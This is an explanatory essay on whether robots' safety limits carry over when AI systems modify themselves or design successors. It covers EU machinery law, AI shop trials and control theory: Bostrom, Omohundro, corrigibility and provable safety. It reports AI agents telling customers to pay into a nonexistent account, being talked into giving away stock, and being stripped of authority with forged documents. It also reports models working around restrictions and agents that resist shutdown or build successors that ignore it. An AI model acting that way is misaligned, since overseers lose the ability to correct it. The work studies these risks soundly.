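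This may be the most promising published method for a safety cap, because a person can read the list of constraints and see what is missing. In the part of the drone model that Wilhelm and colleagues print, the drone must have a top speed of at least 5 m/s and fly for at least ten minutes. Other constraints match the battery to the motors and the propellers to the frame. Top speed and payload are among the goals to maximise, but the printed constraints include no upper limit on either and nothing about people nearby. Reversing one inequality sign would make 5 m/s the maximum speed instead of the minimum top speed.

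Even then, the solver would cap only the calculated speed. The formula assumes values for drag and efficiency, and a drone with less drag than assumed would fly faster than calculated. If a cap is added to the model late, someone also has to recheck the designs already chosen without it. Of the 43 best wheeled robots from an early version of the model, 19 broke at least one constraint in the final version.

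Wilhelm and colleagues do not report building or ordering any of their designs, and a listed part does not change a robot until someone buys and installs it.

### Agents that buy goods and hire people

AI purchasing agents have mostly been tested on buying snacks. In Project Vend, which Anthropic described in June 2025, the company and the testing firm Andon Labs had the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web for products, set prices, talk to customers and order stock, including items other than food. Its emails to wholesalers went to Andon Labs, whose staff played the wholesalers and stocked the shelves. Every purchase therefore went through a person, although the agent was not told this.

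Most of Claudius's mistakes were commercial. It refused requests for harmful goods, but one employee's request for a tungsten cube led it to stock up on metal cubes, which nobody had planned for the office shop to sell. It sold them at a loss. It also gave discounts to people who argued for them, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

In a second phase, reported in December 2025, newer Claude models ran shops in San Francisco, New York and London, and a second agent acted as chief executive to supervise the shopkeeper. The shops mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times before promising anything. The second agent was a weak supervisor, approving requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The agents were also willing to fix a price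 for a large delivery of onions months ahead, until an employee pointed out that US law bans trading in onion futures.

The Wall Street Journal tried a similar shop in its newsroom in late 2025. Reporters persuaded the shop's agent to give away its stock, and one of them used forged board documents to strip the supervising agent of its authority. The shop's agent also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and it lost more than $1,000 overall.

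The trials reported in 2026 gave agents more freedom. In Anthropic's Project Deal, Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, each with a $100 budget. The agents closed 186 deals without asking the employees for approval, and the employees then handed over the goods in person. Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna, which had a payment card, a phone number and an email address. Luna hired tradespeople to paint and fit out the shop and recruited two shop workers, whom Andon Labs formally employed.

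Luna's use of tradespeople is more relevant to robots than the snacks are. An agent without a body can still change physical things if it can pay someone to do the work, and a contractor who puts up shelves on an agent's instructions might also fit a motor to a robot.

None of these agents was buying parts for a robot, and there appears to be no public case of an AI agent buying parts to exceed a robot's safety limit. Agents have separately designed robots, chosen components, spent money and hired people, but nobody seems to have published a system that does all of this for one machine. The weakest step in such a system might be choosing the parts, given GPT-5.5's results without a solver.

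The shop trials suggest that a person who approves purchases can stop a bad one, but only if they recognise it as bad. A spending limit would not help much, since a stronger motor can cost less than a games console. The approver would need to know which robot the motor was for and that robot's intended force limit, and order forms don't normally include either.

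## The European rules on machines that change themselves

Nobody in the shop trials had a duty to check a purchase against a robot's force limit, but European machinery law sometimes imposes such a duty. Lawmakers wrote the newest version of that law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), partly with learning machines in mind. Usually called the Machinery Regulation, it replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027.

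Before selling a machine or putting it into use, the manufacturer has to assess its risks, design it to meet the safety requirements in Annex III, write technical documentation and attach the CE mark. Annex III states what the manufacturer has to achieve but sets no general cap on a robot's force or speed. Standards such as ISO 10218 supply the figures. These standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer who doesn't follow one has to show another way of meeting the requirements. Each member state sets its own penalties, which may be criminal for serious breaches. The United States has no comparable federal law on machinery design, and its robot makers rely mainly on voluntary standards such as R15.06.

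### What the manufacturer has to foresee

The risk assessment must cover hazards that may arise during the machine's life from "an intended evolution" of its behaviour, if they are foreseeable when the machine goes on sale. The Regulation's recitals, the opening paragraphs that explain its purpose, extend this to software updates foreseen at that time. The manufacturer must then reduce the risks in the same order as under ISO 12100, starting with the design.

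Suppose a sorting arm learns to work faster with practice. On the natural reading of the rules, the manufacturer has to assess the arm at the highest speed its learning could reach, not only at its speed at delivery. An inherent limit makes this much easier. If the motors can't move the arm faster than 0.25 m/s, the manufacturer knows its top speed without having to predict what the software will learn. If the arm is fast and strong, the manufacturer needs a cap that learning can't change, and has to show that it can't.

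This duty covers only changes that the manufacturer intends. If the arm instead learned to throw parts into a bin, which nobody had planned, the duty would not cover the flying parts, but Annex III separately forbids a machine to eject a piece it is holding. After the sale, a manufacturer who has reason to believe that a machine breaks the requirements must correct, withdraw or recall it, and must tell the authorities if it is dangerous. Where the state of the art makes a requirement's objective impossible to meet, the manufacturer only has to come as close to it as possible.

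### Changes the control system has to prevent

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III, on control systems, has the rule most relevant to whether limits survive self-modification. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions as part of the risk assessment. The control system must then prevent the machine or an operator from changing settings or rules "where such modifications could lead to hazardous situations", including while the machine is learning.

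The rule appears twice in slightly different words. One version leaves it unclear whether the machine must have generated the change or the setting, but a comma in the other suggests the change.

The Regulation allows a robot to modify itself, for example by adjusting its grip, route or even speed, provided that no setting within its reach would be hazardous. This condition is close to the earlier test for whether a limit survives a change of software. The obvious way to comply is to keep the thresholds in a separate safety controller that the learning software can't write to.

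The ban covers changes to settings and rules, but not to parts. A robot could fit itself with a longer forearm or pick up a 10 kg load without changing any setting, but its old speed limit may then no longer protect people. The section also has a general requirement that control systems prevent hazardous situations, which could be interpreted as covering such cases.

Annex III adds three requirements for machines with self-evolving behaviour that work with varying levels of autonomy:

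- The control system must not make the machine act beyond "its defined task and movement space".
- Software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine in order to maintain its "inherent safety".

The movement space limits where a robot can move, and the manufacturer may enforce it through hardware or software. It does not limit strength, since an arm could push ten times as hard without leaving the space. The manufacturer also decides how narrowly to define the task, which could be as specific as "tightening the screws on this housing" or as broad as "helping in the home". Building a successor would presumably fall outside a robot's task unless the manufacturer had included it.

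### Records of interference

Section 1.1.9, "Protection against corruption", is mainly about tampering. The manufacturer must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and intentional corruption. The machine must be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely. It must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software and any change to that software or its configuration, legitimate or not. Connecting another device, even a remote one, must not lead to a hazardous situation, so the section also covers a robot that takes commands from an AI model on a distant server.

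Section 1.2.1 also requires a log of interventions and of the safety software versions uploaded after the sale. The log must cover five years from each upload and serves only to demonstrate compliance when an authority makes a reasoned request.

The wording on modifications does not specify who makes them, so the machine probably has to record a change that it has learned. The duty is narrower for hardware, covering only components that transmit signals or data and matter for access to safety-critical software. A motor is not normally one of these, so the law apparently would not require a record of a robot gaining a stronger motor, unless the swap also changed the software or its configuration.

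Official guidance on these points is incomplete. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* describes the handbook that the European Commission is preparing. On 5 November 2026 the Commission's expert group endorsed a chapter on section 1.1.9 and the two parts of section 1.2.1 on outside influences and the log. The chapter does not cover the ban on machine-made changes, and the drafters had not yet fully agreed on AI safety functions or finished the text on autonomous mobile machines. A European standard on protection against corruption, EN 50742, has reached its final draft, according to IBF Solutions. The finished handbook will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can give binding interpretations, according to the minutes in the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025).

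### Which learning systems need an outside assessor

Most robot makers may assess their own products, because neither industrial arms nor humanoids are on the Regulation's list of high-risk categories. The list does include safety components sold on their own that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It also includes machines with such a safety system built in, but the outside assessment of those machines covers only the safety system.

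The assessor is a "notified body", an independent organisation that a member state has approved for the work. Depending on the procedure the manufacturer chooses, the notified body examines the design, checks each unit or audits the manufacturer's quality system.

A learning system is in these categories only if it performs a safety function, meaning that it is there to reduce a risk and that the risk could rise if it fails. Consider a mobile robot with two learning systems, one that recognises people and stops the robot, and one that works out how to pack boxes. The first needs an outside assessment. The second doesn't, however much it learns, as long as something else keeps people safe. A manufacturer can therefore avoid the outside assessment by surrounding a learning robot with conventional safety controls, which is also a good way to keep a monitored limit out of the robot's reach. (A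 conventional people detector is on a second, milder list. Its maker may assess it alone only by following official European standards that cover all the relevant requirements.)

The recitals justify the stricter treatment on the grounds that such systems depend on data and are opaque, autonomous and connected. Few machines seem to be affected so far. At the European Commission's meeting in April 2025, a representative of the European standards bodies said that not many appeared to use AI-based safety systems.

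The list can change, and a study of accident data is under way to support possible revisions, according to *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, a report by CECE, the trade body for construction-equipment makers. New kinds of robot have a short accident record, but the Commission can also add a category to the stricter list if the category poses a serious risk and the methods for assessing that risk are uncertain.

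### The dispute over "self-evolving"

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". The phrase could cover only systems that keep learning while in use, or it could also cover systems that learned during training and have stayed fixed since. The difference matters commercially because most machine-learning systems in use are fixed after training.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, expects the broad reading to prevail. It argues that the risks come from how a learned system responds to unfamiliar situations, whether or not it is still learning. Intertek sells assurance services for AI, so the broad reading would bring it business. Still, the recitals give its argument some support, because a fixed neural network can be just as opaque and dependent on its training data as one that keeps learning.

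The narrow reading fits the words better, because a fixed model does not evolve and the recitals exempt software "incapable of learning or evolving" from outside assessment. But the same sentence describes the exempt software as programmed only to carry out certain automated functions, and nobody programs a neural network in quite that sense. The drafting history doesn't show which reading is right. The Commission's 2021 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202*, took its definition of "artificial intelligence system" from the planned AI Act, but the final Regulation omits it. Lawmakers may have wanted a narrower category, or only to avoid depending on another law still under negotiation.

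Both readings cover robots that keep learning in use. A system like Yang and Xu's is harder to classify, because the language model stays fixed and only the text it is given before each task changes. If that text affected a safety function, a test based on behaviour, the word used in the Regulation, would cover the system, but a test based on the model's parameters would not.

### Substantial modification

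Once a machine is in use, its legal position after a change depends largely on whether the change is a "substantial modification". A company that carries one out takes on the manufacturer's duties and has to assess the affected machine again. The Regulation's definition has five elements, and a change must meet all of them:

- Somebody or something modifies the machine by physical or digital means.
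- The modification comes after the machine has gone on sale or into use.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires either new guards or protective devices that make it necessary to modify the existing safety control system, or additional measures to keep the machine stable or mechanically strong.

The last element excludes many dangerous changes. A change is probably not substantial if a plain fence bolted to the floor would deal with the new risk, because the safety control system can stay as it is. If the fence needs a door with a switch that the safety controller has to read, the change probably is substantial. Repairs and maintenance don't count as substantial changes as long as the machine still meets the requirements.

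Because of the third element, the definition excludes changes that the manufacturer planned for a robot to make to itself. Those changes belong in the original risk assessment, and the manufacturer remains responsible for them. Only an unplanned change can make somebody else responsible as a new manufacturer.

Nothing in the definition requires a human to make the change, so a change that a robot makes to itself can qualify.

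### Four changes to a robot arm

The first example is a learned speed setting. In the earlier calculation for a cobot, an arm without a load could strike a worker's chest at up to 0.63 m/s. Suppose the arm learns to run at 0.8 m/s, which raises the calculated force from 280 to 358 N. If the arm's own software could raise the speed cap that far, the control system already violates section 1.2.1, and the fault lies in the original design.

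Whether the new speed is also a substantial modification depends on how one reads the word "require" in the definition. One could argue that the change doesn't require a new guard, because restoring the old cap would remove the risk. One could also argue that it does require a new protective device, because an arm that keeps the new speed would need something like a laser scanner connected to the safety controller. The second reading seems better, because the definition concerns what the modification requires, and restoring the old cap would undo the modification.

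A new gripper is not a substantial modification if the manufacturer planned for it. The manufacturer is usually the integrator, since an arm that can't yet perform a specific job generally counts as "partly completed machinery". An unplanned gripper with narrower fingers raises the pressure in a collision, so someone has to lower the arm's speed. If that is enough to deal with the risk, the change requires no new guard and is probably not substantial. An unplanned gripper with a blade may be dangerous at any useful speed. If the arm then needs a scanner that stops it when someone comes near, the change is substantial.

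No robot is known to have fitted itself with a stronger motor, but such a change would probably count as a "substantial modification" because it is physical, is not planned by the manufacturer, and lets the arm press harder. Making the arm safe again would probably require either new monitoring connected to the safety controller or a stronger frame or base. The classification is doubtful if the arm moves from Class I to Class II of ISO 10218 and so needs more reliable controls, because improving existing controls may not be the "addition" of a protective device. The motor's seller would generally have no duty under the Regulation to ask what it was for, because the Regulation excludes electric motors covered by EU rules on low-voltage equipment.

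A wholly new robot is a new machine rather than a modification, so it has to meet the requirements from the beginning, with its own risk assessment, documentation and CE mark. According to the recitals, this also applies to a machine that somebody builds for their own use.

But the Regulation does not require the new robot to keep its predecessor's limits. If the old arm could push with at most 50 N and the new one pushes with 500 N, the manufacturer may still comply, for example by fencing off the new arm and having it stop when the fence door opens. Manufacturers of series-produced machines must take account of design changes, but only to ensure that each unit still meets the requirements. The 50 N cap therefore returns only if the new risk assessment, or a standard that the manufacturer follows, requires it, and humanoids still have no such standard of their own. Even if the cap does return,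 it has not survived the redesign, because people have restored it.

This is a reasonable way to write a safety law, since a strong robot behind a good fence can be safer than a weak one with a sharp tool. But it lets the successor's manufacturer choose how to protect the people around it, so the successor may have a monitored limit where the old robot had an inherent one.

### Who answers for a change the robot made

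The Regulation defines a manufacturer as a "natural or legal person", meaning a human being or an organisation such as a company. Article 18 uses the same words for whoever carries out a substantial modification. A robot is neither a natural nor a legal person, so an unplanned change that it makes to itself can be a substantial modification that no person has clearly carried out.

Three parties could plausibly be responsible for a change. The original manufacturer answers for changes it planned and for those the control system should have prevented. A company that let its robot order and fit parts arguably carried out the work itself, using the robot as it would any other machine it owns. A contractor who bolted on a motor at an AI system's request physically carried out the change, but may have known nothing about the robot's limits.

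No court has ruled on this, since the Regulation doesn't apply yet. The company using the robot seems the most sensible choice, because it can stop the robot and arrange a new assessment. But this is an interpretation, and it offers little protection if the company doesn't know the robot has changed. The duty to record software changes would help the company notice them, but the gap in the rules for hardware would make an unnoticed change of motor more likely.

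Private homes have weaker protection. A non-professional user who substantially modifies their own machine for their own use does not become its manufacturer. If a home robot fitted itself with a stronger motor, the householder would have no duty under the Regulation to reassess it. The original manufacturer would still be responsible for the robot's design, but might reasonably argue that nobody could have foreseen the change.

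### Machines outside the Regulation

The Regulation excludes machines "specially designed and constructed for military or police purposes", so a combat robot that redesigned itself would face none of these rules. The exclusion depends on what a machine was built for, so an ordinary warehouse robot remains covered even if an army uses it. In the April 2025 minutes, the European Commission explained that its request for new machinery standards also takes account of civilian machines used by the military.

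The Regulation also excludes machines specially designed for research and meant for temporary use in laboratories. That exclusion would probably cover robots like the Truss Links and the ones that break off their own legs, so the rules on self-evolving machines would not apply to most of the robots known to have altered their own bodies, even if researchers built similar ones in Europe. The rules would apply once somebody sold such a robot or put it to regular work outside the laboratory. A commercial humanoid that a university buys for experiments is not exempt, because its makers did not design it specially for research.

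Home robots may fall under another exclusion, for household appliances that EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment already cover. The recitals give the example of a washing machine with Wi-Fi. The exclusion could be read to include or leave out a humanoid robot that does laundry.

### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. As adopted in 2024, it would have applied its full rules for "high-risk" AI to safety-related AI in machines, alongside the Machinery Regulation. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, changed this when it came into force on 27 July 2026. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the main technical requirements for such AI will now be in the Machinery Regulation, so in principle manufacturers no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Only a few provisions of the AI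 Act still apply to machinery. KAN, a German body for occupational safety and standards, reports in its summary *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the change was long contentious.

The final text, published by the Council of the EU (2026), requires the Commission to add requirements to Annex III that reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on risk management, human oversight, record-keeping, monitoring after the sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. For machines that change themselves, the rules on monitoring after the sale may be the most useful addition, because under the present Regulation manufacturers do most of their work before the sale.

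The amendment also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in products until 2 August 2028, so moving to the Machinery Regulation need not leave a gap if the Commission finishes the new requirements on time. From January 2027 until those requirements apply, section 1.2.1 and the rest of the current Annex III will be the main European safety rules for learning robots. EUROGIP points out that what happens after that depends on exactly what the Commission writes and how well it adapts the AI Act's requirements to machines.

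## The argument that a limited robot need not build limited successors

The Machinery Regulation lets a successor's manufacturer drop the old robot's force cap if something else protects people. Some writers on AI risk expect that a capable enough system could remove such caps without a manufacturer deciding to. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson argue this most directly in a 2026 essay announcing Convergent Robotics, a research group that plans to look for dangerous behaviour in advanced robots. They write that an AI system with physical access to its own hardware could remove its guardrails, which would make safety mechanisms on the robot "much more difficult to harden". In the extreme case, they add, robots could build and maintain other robots, including copies of themselves.

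The argument is presented as an intuition about future systems, not as a finding. It also covers two different problems, since a robot has to remove or replace something to lose a limit in its own body, while a successor may never have had the limit. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) includes the "recursive" design of robots by robots in its survey of risks, but lists it under economic risks, such as job losses and concentrated power, rather than under physical harm.

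### Four premises

Step by step, the argument about successors runs as follows:

- A cap restrains one body.
- Designing, ordering or assembling another body does not require exceeding the cap.
- Whoever or whatever chooses the new design uses some standard, such as speed, cost or the number of tasks completed.
- If the cap lowers a design's score on that standard, the chosen design will lack the cap unless something protects it.

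If all four are true, a limited robot can help produce an unlimited one without breaking its own limit. This doesn't mean that any particular robot will do so.

A robot with limited strength can build a stronger one. An arm capped at 50 N can lift a 2 kg motor, which weighs about 20 N. With suitable gears, a motor of that weight can push with 500 N at 0.1 m/s, since this takes only 50 W. Similarly, builders who can lift perhaps 50 kg assemble cranes that lift hundreds of tonnes. The robot could also order parts, which takes no force.

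Other caps hinder construction more. A robot on a short tether can assemble only what it can reach, and one with a small battery works slowly. But these caps only make the work harder, and the successor has neither a short tether nor a small battery unless its design includes them.

Most of the disagreement is about the last premise. Whether it holds depends on what the system is trying to achieve and who else has a say. Three older lines of work on AI control deal with this question, although none is mainly about robot bodies.

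### Bostrom on stunting

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed controlling an AI more intelligent than people by deliberately weakening it, which he called "stunting". John Danaher's summary of the chapter, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, gives slow hardware, a small memory and restricted data as examples. Bostrom thought stunting posed a dilemma, because a system stunted too much would be just another piece of dumb software, while one stunted too little might overcome its handicaps. Restricting its data is also unreliable, because a very intelligent system might infer a lot about the world from facts about a narrow subject such as peptide chemistry.

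Unlike stunting, a force cap limits a robot's strength without limiting its intelligence. A robot with small motors can use the most capable AI model available, so it partly escapes Bostrom's dilemma and can be physically weak but still useful. For the same reason, the cap does nothing to reduce the system's ability to design a stronger robot.

Caps on the body are closer to what Bostrom called physical "boxing", which includes denying the AI robotic arms and similar devices. He noted that boxing makes a system less useful, which some sponsors and developers may not accept. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, adds that boxing and stunting seem only to delay the problem, because someone less careful can build an unconstrained system. It also says this view may be too pessimistic, since a controlled AI could help people reach a more stable situation.

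### Omohundro on self-improvement

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, gives a more general reason to doubt built-in limits. Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently powerful system with a goal will want to improve its own software or hardware, because an improvement helps with everything it does afterwards. If people try to prevent this, the system "will treat any barriers as problems to solve". If they give it an aversion to changing itself, it might build "proxy agents" to do what it can't do itself. A successor built without the old robot's cap would be such an agent in physical form.

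His example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It would resist being switched off, because it could not play chess while off, and it would try to acquire resources, because they help with almost any goal.

Omohundro supported this with a result from economics, the expected utility theorem. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, spending fuel and gaining nothing. According to the theorem, an agent avoids all such losses only if it behaves as if it maximises the expected value of a single score. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to find and remove their own inconsistencies, and so come closer to behaving this way.

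The theorem doesn't specify what the score measures, however, so an agent could consistently prefer to stay weak. Omohundro's conclusion about barriers therefore applies only where removing the barrier serves the system's goals, as it would for the chess robot.

### Corrigibility and its inheritance

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, looked for goals that would give a system no reason to resist its programmers. They call a system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. One of their requirements is that a corrigible system stay corrigible when it modifies itself, and that any subsystems or new agents it creates be corrigible too. This is close to requiring that successors inherit a limit, but it preserves the ability to correct the system rather than a cap on its strength.

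They tested the idea on an imaginary agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. In a method called utility indifference, the agent's score U is

U = U_N if nobody presses the button, and U = U_S + f if somebody does,

where f = E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed]

- U_N is the score for the agent's normal task.
- U_S is the score for shutting down safely.
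- E means the expected value, given the action the agent is considering.
- f is a correction that makes the two cases equally attractive.

The correction is there so that the agent won't give up anything to cause or prevent the button press. Once somebody presses the button, f no longer depends on what the agent does next, so the agent shuts down as intended.

The method fails when the agent builds something. Soares and colleagues imagine it writing the control software for heavy construction machinery. It can make the machines stop safely when somebody presses the button, or it can save a little effort and leave that out. With invented numbers, the choice looks like this:

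| | Machines that obey the button | Machines that ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected task score (U_N) | 99 | 100 |
| Expected shutdown score (U_S) | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction (f) | 99 | 1,100 |
| Total if nobody presses the button | 99 | 100 |
| Total if somebody presses it | 99 | 100 |

The agent prefers the machines that ignore the button, because the correction cancels the whole loss of 1,000 points. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain on the task and however large the harm at shutdown. An agent scored this way has no reason to do any work to make its successors obey.

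A robot would likewise have no reason to give its successor a force cap if the cap counted only in the shutdown score. Designers could instead count the cap in the score for the normal task, but they would then have to decide how much speed or output it is worth. Soares and colleagues faced a similar question about shutdown and left it open. If an agent had to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else, it might spend most of its resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

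They reject the obvious fix of subtracting points for every new agent built without a button, because the agent would still have a reason to look for successors that fall just outside the penalty's definition. They compare the fix to adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil in a toaster that burns bread. They think a system shouldn't run such a search at all, even if people expect the search to fail.

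Their proof covers only one way of combining two scores and doesn't show that every method must fail. They mention a version by Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors, that avoids this failure but makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, and so take bad gambles. The narrower lesson for robots is that a system can obey a safety command perfectly and still have no reason to build machines that obey it.

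### Other people own the factories

Even if a limited robot designs a strong successor, someone must still make the motors, supply the electricity and put the parts together, and for now people control nearly all of this. Alt and colleagues point out that building and running fleets of robots takes factories, supply chains and service networks, which they expect to favour a few very large companies. If so, a small number of organisations could refuse to build a dangerous design. In a review of Bostrom's book quoted in the reading-group notes, Brian Clegg thought people could if necessary shut down the power station that supplies an AI.

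Dependence on others may also change what a system tries to do. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considers AIs that might defeat humanity but can't be confident of it. A lower chance of success makes conflict less attractive relative to cooperation, and a system that needs other people's factories has much to gain by cooperating.

This objection is strong today, but factory owners protect people only if they want to keep the cap. An owner may well prefer a faster robot, just as many firms in the German surveys tolerated bypassed safeguards. A system could then cooperate fully with its owner and still produce a successor without the cap.

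The protection could also weaken as robots do more of the work. Alt and colleagues warn that when people automate a process, they gradually lose the practical understanding they need to maintain or control it. Engineers who no longer build robots would find it harder to spot a missing cap in a new design.

### A system might value the limit

Omohundro expected systems to protect their goals, because a system judges any future change by the goals it has now. If one of those goals were to keep robots gentle, the system would have a reason to build gentle successors without anyone forcing it, and the limit would survive in the full sense.

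Whether a robot's limits carry over to its successors depends largely on how the designers word its goal. Omohundro's example is a chess robot that counts its wins in an internal register. If its goal is to maximize the number in the register, it can raise the number without playing, which wouldn't satisfy a goal of winning actual games. Similarly, a robot whose goal is to keep its own arm's force below 50 N can design a successor whose arm pushes with 500 N without violating that goal. A goal that covers every machine the robot helps to build would rule this out, but the robot would then have to predict the forces of machines that don't exist yet.

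A robot that protects its goals also protects any mistakes in them. Soares and colleagues expect a system to resist changes to its goals even if it understands that its programmers meant something different. Suppose engineers learn that 50 N is too much for some part of the body and want to lower the cap to 35 N. A robot that strongly values the original cap might resist the change and pass the wrong figure on to its successors. Designers therefore need a system that values the cap but still accepts corrections to it, and how to build one is the unsolved problem of corrigibility.

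Omohundro also allowed some exceptions to goal protection. In one, a system deletes part of its goals to save storage because it expects never to need that part. He thought this unlikely, and a force cap would take up hardly any storage. But a system might expect never to need a safety rule that almost never applies.

Anthropic's October 2026 report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* describes cases in which the company's models acted in unintended ways, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The report is about software, so it is only indirect evidence about robot bodies, but it weakens the assumption that a system will respect a limit somebody has set even if it has not adopted that limit as its own.

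### Weakness can be useful

The argument applies only to caps that lower a design's score, and some caps raise it. Makers of humanoids want light robots anyway, because lighter robots use less energy. Customers may also pay more for a home robot that clearly can't hurt a child.

Weakness can be a strategic advantage. Another of Omohundro's exceptions, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is that a system may gain by visibly changing its own goals. His example is a system that deters an attack by committing itself to costly revenge. By the same logic, a system could benefit from building visibly weak robots, because people would let them into homes and hospitals where strong robots would not be allowed. Inherent limits suit this purpose well, since an inspector can check a small motor more easily than a large program.

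But this advantage lasts only as long as people can inspect the robots and reject them, and it depends on the job. A maker can sell a weak robot for homes and a strong one for warehouses, and the success of the weak one doesn't stop anyone from building the strong one. Usefulness may therefore preserve a cap in only some successors.

### Present systems lack the skill

No robot is known to have designed, ordered and built its own successor. Soares and colleagues note that programmers can easily make a simple agent shut down at the press of a button. This becomes difficult when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the button or building new agents without one. Omohundro likewise limited his claims to sufficiently powerful systems.

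The technology writer Kevin Kelly called the idea that AIs will reprogram themselves "the least likely of many scenarios". He pointed out that evolution seems to have made human minds hard to reprogram from within, perhaps because easy access would be harmful, and that AIs might need the same protection. He also expected people to keep correcting AIs whose decisions they dislike.

Kelly's forecast has only partly held up. Some AI agents now rewrite the instructions they work from, as in Yang and Xu's experiment with a simulated arm, but people designed that process and prevented the agent from changing the safety rules. Robots may also be slower to correct than software because, as Alt and colleagues point out, shutting down or reconfiguring a fleet may require physical work in many warehouses, hospitals and homes.

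A more basic reply is that a limit can disappear without any system trying to escape it. The design searches described earlier favoured stronger bodies whenever strength raised the score and nothing penalised it. This is a good reason to separate the argument about successors from Omohundro's claims about drives. If those claims are right, a capable system may work against its limits, but even if they are wrong, a limit can be lost because nobody included it in the design problem, which can already happen with today's software.

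Robots' lack of skill is therefore evidence that they will not soon produce unlimited successors by themselves. It is much weaker evidence that caps will last, because engineers are working to make robots more skilled.

### Hardware that checks proofs

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose a remedy that doesn't depend on the AI's goals. People would write a formal specification, an exact statement of what a machine may do. An AI would write the control code and a mathematical proof that the code meets the specification. Secure hardware in the machine would check the proof and block any code without a valid one.

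The plan relies on proofs being quick to check, even when finding them means searching an enormous number of possibilities. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker for a widely used proof system that is only 300 lines of code. The AI could write the code and the proof, but would not be allowed to write the checker. People would have to understand the specification and the checker, but not the proof or the AI that found it.

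They call hardware that checks an action against a specification a "provable contract", and want to use such contracts in robots and factories. A "provable meta-contract" would control who may create or change other contracts. Applied to successors, a contract could stop a factory from building any robot without a proof that it respects the force cap, and a meta-contract could prevent an AI system from rewriting that rule. They hope to prevent uncontrolled self-replication, among other dangers. They also suggest AI hardware that stops working without a steady supply of digital tokens, and compare it to bacteria that need a rare chemical.

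Tegmark and Omohundro call provable safety the only path to controllable AI of human level or above. If no proof of safety exists, they argue, there must be some way to violate safety, and a powerful AI may find it. This inference holds within a mathematical model of the machine, but it doesn't show that the model matches the real machine.

Critics focus mainly on that gap. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used a formal verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could rule out certain faults in the program, but not a broken transistor or a bad landing. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification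 is Overrated* that such proposals only move the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model of the world is accurate enough.

A proof might guarantee that a robot arm's software never commands more than a certain torque at a joint. If somebody then fits a shorter lever, the arm can push harder even though the proof is still valid.

Some of Dickson's other objections matter less for force caps. For example, he argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating a human body, with some 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes. A reader replied in a comment on Dickson's essay that the proposals concern narrower questions, such as whether a DNA synthesiser can make certain known pathogens. Checking a force cap is a still narrower question, because safety standards already specify the limits. Engineers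 could measure the finished arm and add a margin for error. That would give a useful, well-supported estimate, though not the absolute guarantee that Tegmark and Omohundro want.

Much of the proposal remains unbuilt. Tegmark and Omohundro's list of unsolved problems includes a general framework for provable hardware, reliable sensors, and proofs that a device would detect tampering. They also expect the verified code not to be a neural network, because networks are too messy to verify easily, though many current robots rely on them. A more modest version would let a neural network plan the work and require proofs only for a small, separate safety controller. AI systems have become far better at finding proofs since 2023, which makes the mathematical part more realistic, but a robot's motors and joints would still need to be physically measured and inspected.

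Even a perfect check inside the old robot would not limit a successor built elsewhere. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore call for a global industry standard that would prevent powerful hardware from running unproven code. For robot bodies, the check would also have to cover the factories that make them, and any factory without it could still build the stronger design.
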